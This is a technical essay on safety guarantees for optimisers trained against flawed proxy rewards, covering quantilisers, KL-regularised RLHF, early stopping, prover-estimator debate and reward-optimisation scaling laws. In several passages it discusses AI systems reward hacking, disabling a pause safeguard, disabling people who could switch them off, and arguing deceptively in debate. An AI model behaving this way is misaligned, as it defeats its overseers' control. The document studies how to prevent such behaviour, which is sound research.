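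The worst-case question also applies to any safeguards a developer adds. Suppose a system has a flawed reward model and a rule that pauses it when it gains new capabilities. A perfect optimiser will disable the rule if that raises its score. To pass the omnipotence test, the system as a whole must have either no incentive to get around the pause or no available policy that does so. A developer who can't show this has to rely on some limit to the optimiser's strength.

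## The case for assuming a bounded optimiser

The most direct way to limit an optimiser is for developers to set how hard it may optimise the learned objective and then prove that this much optimisation is safe. The objective can be badly wrong about extreme outputs, as long as the system seldom chooses them. The system loses some proxy reward under this limit, and the proof requires a reasonably safe starting point.

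### The quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser with that objective has no reason to care whether it crashes the market. Taylor's quantiliser works like this:

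1. Take a reference distribution over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
3. Keep the top fraction q, counted by probability under the reference distribution.
4. Draw one action at random from that fraction, in proportion to the reference probabilities.

At q = 1 the agent imitates the reference distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only actions the reference distribution sometimes produces. A simple approximation for q = 0.01 is to draw 10,000 actions, rank them, and pick one of the best 100 at random. This takes a lot of computation when q is small, since finding one action in the top billionth takes about a billion draws.

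The safety proof is short. Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the proxy ignores. Write p(a) for the action's reference probability and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser spreads a total probability of 1 over actions whose reference probabilities add up to q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

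Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives the bound:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ p(a)·c(a)/q = E_p[c]/q

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions incur it. If the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by an average of k over the reference distribution, counting underestimates as zero, the quantiliser's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q.

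Taylor also proved that no other rule that satisfies this bound for every cost function gets more proxy reward. Any such rule must keep each action's probability at or below p(a)/q, because if one action exceeded this cap, a cost function that put all the cost on that action would break the bound. A quantiliser collects the most proxy reward possible under these caps by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-100 has the same cap of 100 on the density ratio as a quantiliser with q = 0.01, but its choice lands on average at the 99.0th percentile of proxy reward, compared with the 99.5th for the quantiliser.

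#### A worked example

Suppose the reference distribution for the trading system is what human traders do, with these invented numbers in thousands of dollars:

| Kind of plan | Share of reference distribution | Profit (proxy) | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Skilled | 9.99% | 50 | 0 |
| Crashes the market | 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

True reward is profit minus hidden cost. Different agents then do as follows:

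| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected cost | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 0.01% | 14.1 | 1 | 13.1 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 51 | 10 | 41 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 1% | 59.5 | 100 | −40.5 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

The quantiliser with q = 0.1 does best because many skilled plans rank just below the harmful ones. Without them, selecting harder would mostly add crashes, and imitation would be the better choice. Costs here rise by the full factor of 1/q that the guarantee allows, since every crash plan falls in the top fraction. The guarantee also holds at q = 0.01, but the extra profit doesn't justify a hundredfold increase in cost. So a developer needs some estimate of the average hidden cost to choose q.

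### Repeated decisions

The proof covers a single draw. If an agent makes T decisions and quantilises each one separately, the cap on the density ratio of the whole sequence is (1/q)^T.

Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and is scored on their sum, with all pairs equally likely under the reference distribution. If it quantilises each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers will be above 0.875. Such pairs have a probability of 1/64 under the reference distribution, so if only they cause harm, the expected harm could be 64 times as high as under that distribution. If the agent instead quantilises the pair as a whole with the same q, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected harm can be at most eight times as high.

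The problem can get much worse over a long series of decisions. A trading system might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin flip as the reference distribution. No single decision can be more than twice as likely as under the coin flip. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million minutes, the system's trades could spell out a dangerous program, even though the coin flip would produce that sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2 to the power of a million.

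One reply is to quantilise whole policies. The factor then stays at 1/q however long the policy runs, but the selection is spread over all the decisions. Choosing a policy from the top 1% amounts to less than 7 bits of selection, or an average of less than a tenth of a bit per decision over 100 decisions. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a commenter notes that chaining 100 actions from the 99th percentile is not the same as picking a 99th-percentile policy. The commenter isn't sure this is all bad, since people who want a cure for cancer want the system to end up somewhere new.

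The other reply is to assume more about the harm. If the total harm is a sum in which each term depends on one decision, quantilising each decision separately still raises the total by a factor of at most 1/q. The trading example breaks this assumption because the harm depends on the sequence. A weaker assumption is that the harm is a penalty attached to each state of the world. Then it is enough to limit how much more often the agent visits any state than the reference policy would. If the states and transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find the best trade-off between proxy reward and this limit in polynomial time. This works for small models, but nobody can list every relevant state of the world. MIRI lists repeated games among the weaknesses of ordinary quantilisers that need further work.

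The same arithmetic applies to language models that act as agents. Best-of-100 on one response has a cap of 100, but applying it to each of 50 responses gives a cap of 100^50 on the whole transcript.

### Trouble in the reference distribution

The bound is relative, so the safety it guarantees depends on how safe the reference distribution is. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might cause one in 10,000. That rate may be acceptable if the disaster is a lost customer, but not if it is a war. A developer can reduce the risk by raising q or using a more cautious reference distribution.

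Taylor raised a harder version of this problem. Ordinary actions may have enormous indirect effects that nobody foresees. Across everything people do, the good and bad effects might roughly cancel out, so the reference distribution looks harmless on average. But a quantiliser that discards 90% of the actions could discard those with hidden benefits and keep those with hidden harms.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee survives this. In his model, the true reward is the proxy plus a hidden reward, and the hidden reward averages at least −k over human demonstrations. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on what values the hidden reward can take:

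| Hidden reward of any action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| At most c | Quantiliser |
| At least −c | Maximiser or imitator, depending on k and c |
| No limit either way | Imitator |

In the case that favours quantilisers, the hidden reward can lower the total by at most (k + (1 − q)·c)/q. With k = 1, q = 0.1 and no hidden benefits (c = 0), this bound is 10. If actions can have hidden benefits of up to 100 (c = 100), it rises to 910. The 90% of demonstrated actions that the quantiliser discards could then each have a hidden benefit of 100, and the 10% that it keeps could each have a hidden loss of 910, while the average over all demonstrations would still be −1.

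So the quantiliser's guarantee suits tasks in which the proxy captures nearly all the benefits and the unforeseen effects are nearly all bad. Making money or passing unit tests might fit that description. A system with broad influence over the world probably wouldn't, because its ordinary actions could have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad.

A quantiliser also needs a reference distribution, which could come from predicting what a particular person would do next. An excellent predictor might be almost certain of her next action, which would leave the quantiliser nothing to choose from. One way round this is to vary the thoughts she starts with, since people fail to act on many plans only because the plans never occurred to them. Language models partly help because they already assign probabilities to a wide range of responses, but those responses may not be safe enough for a quantiliser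 to make some of them 100 times as likely.

### Is a quantiliser a maximiser in disguise?

Another objection is that a quantiliser with q = 2^(−n) gets about as much proxy reward as a maximiser that has to describe its strategy in n bits. In a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the reference distribution, about one in 2^n will be in the top fraction q. The first of these should appear within roughly the first 2^n entries, so the maximiser can specify it by its position, using about n bits. Conversely, if the reference distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, each n-bit strategy has a probability of around 2^(−n), and a quantiliser at about that level will do as well as the best of them. For example, a quantiliser that picks from the top millionth is comparable to a maximiser with 20 bits of output. On this argument, anyone who wouldn't trust a superintelligence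 to send short messages has no more reason to trust a quantiliser.

However, the equivalence concerns proxy reward and implies little about harm. It also requires a reference distribution that resembles random short programs. With a human reference distribution, 20 bits are enough to pick out one of about a million things a person might have done. Few of those are likely to be catastrophic, while a million random strategies for a powerful machine might include many catastrophes. The objection does show that a quantiliser's safety comes mainly from the reference distribution rather than from a modest q.

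Other critics think the problem is conflicting goals. A machine whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips might still disable the people who could switch it off. This is a serious problem for a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold, because a plan that disables everyone may easily clear the threshold. MIRI mentions a related worry, that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its job.

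A quantiliser partly addresses both. If only one plan in 100,000 from the reference distribution disables people or builds a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan with probability at most 1 in 1,000. But this protection fails if high proxy reward requires harm. If harmful plans score highest and make up more than a fraction q of the reference distribution, the quantiliser will choose only harmful plans. Some researchers therefore prefer to choose among adequate plans by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power a plan gives the agent, rather than at random.

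### Tests of quantilisers

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.

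The quantilisers were neural networks that imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy. The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers got more true reward than the maximisers in every task.

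The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, but larger values of q hardly helped. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds for the maximiser baselines but not for imitation.

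The poor result in Video Pinball is odd because it was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, since the hidden reward there could never be positive. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 380 pinball games and 901 Mountain Car runs, so the top 1% is about four games and nine runs, compared with 38 runs in Hopper. The proof assumes an agent that samples from the exact top fraction, but a network trained on a few examples only approximates it.

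*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a different kind of error, in which the observed reward is exactly right in most states but can be arbitrarily wrong in a few. For example, a cleaning robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper's agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

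Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let f be the fraction of states with corrupt rewards, and suppose that high rewards are common, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of states worth δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), and any other state on the list has a true reward of at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which gives:

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √f)²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. At 1% the bound is 0.19, and at 10% it is 0.53. A maximiser can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions, because it goes wherever the observed reward is highest, and that can be a corrupt state even if there is only one.

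Whether randomness helps depends on what the agent randomises over. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that adds random noise to its choice of action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one. Sampling from high-scoring policies may also fail, because they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues give a general version of the quantilising agent that avoids this by choosing policies that draw on separate sets of states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

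They also ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1. The figures below are average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, maximises the observed reward here.

| Good tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
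|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The formula gives δ = 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25. That setting did best with four good tiles but was barely better than Q-learning with one good tile. The formula's guarantee assumes that high rewards are common, but most tiles in this grid are nearly worthless, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.45 for most of the quantilising agents, because a single unlucky draw can leave an agent on the corrupt tile permanently.

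### Related methods for language models

Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to a quantiliser in ordinary use. It makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, which limits hidden harms in the same way a quantiliser does. More recent work tries to choose carefully how much selection to apply.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which further selection distorts the model's output without increasing the true reward. Under the paper's conditions, as selection increases, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, a simple search can find the peak.

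The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution instead of fixing it. This lets a developer set the strength of selection to any value, not only whole numbers. By the same argument as for best-of-n, the density ratio can't exceed the average number of samples.

A threshold of this kind maximises average true reward, which a quantiliser's bound isn't designed to do. But finding the peak requires some measurement of true reward, and the peak may move when the prompts change. The quantiliser's bound requires no such measurement once q is fixed, though it can be very loose.

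*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the score but not the sampling. It subtracts a penalty from the reward model's estimate for each response, small if the response is typical and large if it is atypical, and then picks the response with the highest corrected score. If the penalty is always at least as large as the reward model's overestimate, the corrected score never exceeds the true reward, so a response can't be picked merely because the reward model overestimated it.

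Best-of-n with a penalty on unusual responses relies on detecting those responses rather than on limiting the optimiser. A quantiliser limits the damage from an error that nobody has noticed, whereas best-of-n still favours any overrated response that the penalty misses. But a good penalty allows much stronger selection among responses that are both typical and excellent.

### Knowing when to stop

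Developers can also bound training by stopping it early. Goldilocks' Law showed that a useful amount of optimisation pressure exists for some proxy, but it doesn't give the stopping point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point from the geometry of the problem.

As in the proof about unhackable proxies, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and each expected reward increases in a fixed direction. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, this also raises the true reward until the path meets a face.

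The path then has to continue along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction can be more than 90° from the direction of the true reward, and then the true reward falls.

#### An example with a household robot

A hypothetical robot has ten hours a day to divide between cooking, cleaning and standing idle. The true value of an hour is 2 for cooking, 1 for cleaning and 0 for standing idle. The proxy swaps the values for cooking and cleaning but also gives idle time 0.

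| Stage | Cooking | Cleaning | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle time left | 2 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Proxy optimum | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to turn idle hours into cleaning, which also benefits the owner. Once the idle hours run out, the path has reached a face of the polytope. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace cooking with cleaning, which lowers the true reward.

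#### The stopping rule

The rule needs one number from the developer, an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. This angle is a version of the STARC distance. Training should stop before the next step if:

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

A step that gains proxy reward at the steepest possible rate points in the direction of the proxy. A slower step points away from it by some angle φ and gains proxy reward at cos φ times the steepest rate. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy decreases on that step exactly when φ + θ > 90°, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. On the path of steepest ascent, the rate of gain never increases, so steps after the stopping point would be no safer.

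In the robot example, the angle between the two rewards is 60°, so the threshold is sin 60°, or about 0.87. Turning idle time into cleaning gains proxy reward at the full rate. Swapping cooking for cleaning gains it at half the full rate, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at a true reward of 12. If the developer had wrongly assumed the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would have been 0.34. Training would have continued to the proxy optimum, and the true reward would have fallen to 10.

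#### Results in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, with up to a few hundred states. For each environment they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward at full optimisation was below its peak. The exact figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

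With the stopping rule, the true reward never dropped. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues were somewhat surprised by the size of the losses, but the rule has to stop optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule was unnecessary in about four fifths of their cases, because full optimisation would have caused no drop.

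The second method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across all true rewards within angle θ of the proxy, rather than the best stopping point on a given path. This amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty for moving in directions that don't raise the proxy, and the penalty grows with tan θ.

Both methods depend on the bound θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the true reward can fall as far under the rule as it would under ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from occasional expert judgements. This will probably be difficult, because in the STARC estimates for the simulated robot arm, two equivalent rewards came out far apart. A cautious developer might choose a θ near 90°, but then sin θ is nearly 1, and training has to stop almost as soon as it departs from the steepest direction.

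The rule also requires the frequency of each action in each state, which is hard to estimate in large environments. For a language model, where every partial text is a different state, these frequencies would need heavy approximation. Errors in the other assumptions are less harmful. If θ is larger than necessary, or the rate of gain sometimes increases along the path, training may stop too early but the true reward still won't drop.

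### Limits on computation

An optimiser can also be bounded because it lacks the computing power to find certain outputs. AI safety via debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question, and a human judge's verdict serves as the reward. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, an honest one could find the flaw in any false argument. In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater with limited computing power splits a false claim into many plausible steps, knowing that at least one must be wrong but not which one. The honest debater can't find the wrong step either, so it can't show the judge where the argument fails. Assuming perfect optimisers is therefore less cautious here than assuming bounded ones, because the guarantee relies on the honest debater being able to find every flaw.

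*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol for debaters with limited computing power. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator only has to give probabilities in which the prover can't find a consistent error, even if it can't find the flaw in the prover's argument. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's, as long as the answer to the main question is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities wouldn't overturn it. A long mathematical proof may fail this condition, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Since the result limits one debater's power relative to the other's, developers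 have to keep the two roughly matched but don't need an absolute estimate of either. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the honest strategy.

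## The case for assuming a KL-regularised optimiser

A quantiliser limits density ratios, but developers who train language models on human preferences more often limit KL divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes a KL penalty as part of most RLHF algorithms, although some recent large training runs have omitted it. People who favour assuming a KL-regularised optimiser argue that a guarantee should describe the objective developers write down.

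The mathematics is also convenient. The best policy has a simple formula, and a four-step proof gives a limit on how far any policy near the reference policy can shift an average, including the reward model's average error.

### The objective and its optimum

Write r(y) for the proxy reward of a response y, and τ for the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, training maximises:

E_π[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

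A large τ keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and τ = 0 gives an ordinary maximiser.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. Extra probability on y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − τ·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1), so this rate must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the proxy reward:

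π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this formula back into the objective gives an exact identity, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses to prove that π* is the only optimum:

objective(π) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no policy scores higher than π*. The identity also applies to policies that are not fully trained. If τ is 0.1 and a policy scores 0.1 below the maximum, its KL divergence from π* is exactly 1 nat.

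To see how the optimum changes with τ, suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time, and, 0.1% of the time, a bad answer that the reward model overrates.

| Penalty weight τ | Ordinary (reward 0) | Good (reward 1) | Overrated (reward 3) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.1 |
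| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 6.6 |

The penalty doesn't rule out the overrated answer. At τ = 0.25, the extra reward outweighs the penalty for making that answer almost a thousand times as likely.

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, π* makes no response more than exp(R/τ) times as likely as it was before optimisation. So the exact optimum also has a quantiliser's guarantee, but the cap rises very fast as τ falls. With R = 1, it is about 55 at τ = 0.25 and about 485 million at τ = 0.05. A developer can set a KL budget of K nats instead of a penalty weight. The best policy then has the same form, with τ chosen to use the whole budget.

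Assuming this objective also reduces the data needed for a guarantee. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best penalised score grows like 1/ε for small ε. The usual rate without a penalty is 1/ε², so halving ε takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. However, ε measures the shortfall in penalised score, not in true reward.

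### Reading the penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty does more than slow training. Without it, the optimal language model produces only the highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so it is a different problem from reward hacking. Researchers had already seen fluency and diversity fall in this way in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

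With the penalty, the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/τ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and τ is 1, then π* is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training searches for the policy nearest to π* that the network can represent, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states.

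In the Bayesian reading, the penalty weight τ sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people prefer answer A to answer B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). At τ = 1, training multiplies the relative probability of A and B by exactly these odds. At τ = 0.1, it multiplies the relative probability by the odds raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each supplied the same evidence. Using a low τ therefore means treating the reward model as far more reliable than the comparisons it was trained on.

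The reading also distinguishes between choosing a bad target distribution and failing to reach a good one in training. Korbak and colleagues think the target matters more than the use of reinforcement learning. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty degenerates, while methods that approach a target distribution without maximising a reward get comparable results.

A KL-regularised optimiser is attractive for safety because a response the reference policy hardly ever gives needs very strong evidence before it becomes likely. But a faulty reward model can supply that evidence, as the overrated answer in the table shows. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, though they acknowledge that it has exploitable errors and that annotators in two well-known projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. They also say their account doesn't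 explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### How far K nats can shift an average

A result from statistics accounts for the square root as an upper limit. It applies to sub-Gaussian quantities, whose extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution. Formally, a quantity X with mean μ under the reference policy is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number t:

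E_ref[exp(t(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2)

For any policy π within K nats of the reference policy, the guarantee is then:

|E_π[X] − μ| ≤ σ · √(2K)

The proof reuses the identity from the previous derivation.

1. Set τ = 1 and treat any function f as the reward. The identity says that no policy's objective exceeds log Z, so E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)].
2. Let f be t(X − μ) for some positive t. The sub-Gaussian condition gives t(E_π[X] − μ) ≤ K + σ²t²/2.
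3. Divide by t, so that the shift is at most K/t + σ²t/2.
4. Choose t = √(2K)/σ, which makes this as small as possible. Each term is then σ√(K/2), and they add up to σ√(2K).

Applying the same steps to −X bounds the shift in the other direction. The bound holds for every policy within K nats, whatever procedure produced it. It can't be improved in general, because if X is normally distributed, reweighting by exp(tX) reaches it exactly.

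Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a version of this bound for data analysts who choose which result to report after looking at the data. In one of their examples, a scientist measures how 2,000 genes correlate with weight loss and reports only the strongest correlation. Choosing one of 2,000 results uses at most log 2,000 ≈ 7.6 nats of information, so the reported value is too high by at most 3.9σ on average. Best-of-n sampling has the same structure because it picks the sample with the highest of n imperfect scores.

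Youssef Mroueh applied the bound to language models in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no training algorithm can raise it by more than σ√(2K), which explains why measured gains flatten out.

For a safety guarantee, X should be the reward model's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. A developer can shift the scores to make the average error zero under the reference policy. The bound then gives:

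true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ · √(2K)

Suppose σ is 0.25. Optimisation can then inflate the average proxy reward by at most 0.5 at a KL divergence of 2 nats, 1 at 8 nats, and 2 at 32 nats. If training uses 8 nats and the average proxy reward rises by 3, the average true reward has risen by at least 2, even if nobody knows which answers the reward model overrates.

### The tail assumption does the work

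Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats, so this bound limits the shift in error to 3.4σ. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues for the same procedure has an error term of about 32 (√1,000) times the root-mean-square error. The KL bound is much tighter because it assumes more about rare errors.

In the earlier example, a policy gives a one-in-a-billion answer 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference policy. How much this could add to the average reward error depends on what the developer knows about the error. If the error is sub-Gaussian, an answer that rare can have an error of at most about 6.4σ, so giving it 1% of the time adds at most 0.064σ to the average. But if the developer knows only the root-mean-square error ε, the answer could have an error of about 32,000ε, and giving it 1% of the time could add 316ε, even though the KL divergence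 is the same.

Tang and colleagues prove a bound for a developer in the second position. The penalty is the same under the proxy and the true reward, so it cancels when one of the policy's scores is subtracted from the other, leaving only the average reward error under the new policy. This error is at most the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data times a coverage factor, the square root of the average squared density ratio. Limiting KL divergence doesn't limit this factor.

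The scale σ can also be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response in a million, which it overrates by 1. The standard deviation of its error is 0.001, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.19. A policy 13.8 nats from the reference policy can give the overrated response every time, which shifts the average error by 1. A developer who used 0.001 as σ would calculate a shift of at most 0.005.

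Testing the reward model on ordinary samples won't establish σ, because a test set of 10,000 responses would probably contain none of the responses it overrates. A developer can instead bound σ from the range of the error, since any bounded quantity is sub-Gaussian with σ at most half the width of its range. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so σ could be as large as 1. Keeping the shift below 0.1 would then require limiting the KL divergence to 0.005 nats, which allows almost no training.

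Mroueh also points out that most reward models have no built-in bound, since their last layer can output any number. For tails somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's, he adds a term proportional to K to the limit, which then grows faster than the square root of K. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the guarantee can fail completely with still heavier tails.

### What the budget measures in training

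The theorem uses the exact KL divergence, but developers have to estimate it from sampled responses. A few samples with extreme density ratios can make the estimate unstable, so developers often clip the logarithm of the ratio. In the one-in-a-billion example, the logarithm for the strange answer is about 16. Clipping it at 5 would lower the measured divergence from 0.15 nats to about 0.04. Tang and colleagues show that taking more samples doesn't remove this error, because clipping changes the objective.

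Developers also usually average the divergence over prompts. An average of 5 nats could mean 5 nats on every prompt, or 500 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the others. The bound on the average error holds in both cases, but the limit for a prompt in that 1% is about 32σ, compared with 3.2σ if every prompt has 5 nats. The budget covers only changes in the responses, so if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the preference data, the reward error may grow even though the policy stays close to the reference policy on every prompt.

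When an agent makes many decisions, KL budgets add up, whereas caps on density ratios multiply. Fifty responses at 4 nats each total 200 nats, so the average error of the whole transcript can shift by at most 20 times its scale. However, that scale will usually be larger for a whole transcript than for one response.

### How the budget should grow with the data

None of this tells a developer which K to choose. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the choice to M, the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developers choose which pairs to compare before learning the rewards or seeing the prompt. The gain in true reward over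 the reference policy is then at most:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this formula comes from the four-step proof above. The other term comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gives an average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, which gives the logarithm.

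Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives the full ranking if the labels are exact. For large budgets and datasets, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. With noisy labels, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same rate of growth.

They conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). If p is 0.001, for example, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats and a gain of at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to the budget and raise the maximum gain to 4.2σ. Nobody knows p for a real system, so the result shows how fast to raise the budget but not what level to set.

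The theorem shows that going beyond this budget is useless, but not that it is harmful. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Extra optimisation can do harm only if the reward model is a worse estimate than this, and the theorem doesn't show how much worse real reward models are.

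#### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. They used it to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model, then fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. They repeated this with a simulation of the KL-regularised optimum, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones.

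For each setting, they fitted several curves to ten reward models trained on different amounts of data. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for five of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimiser | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
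| 0.6B | Noisy | Simulated optimum | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
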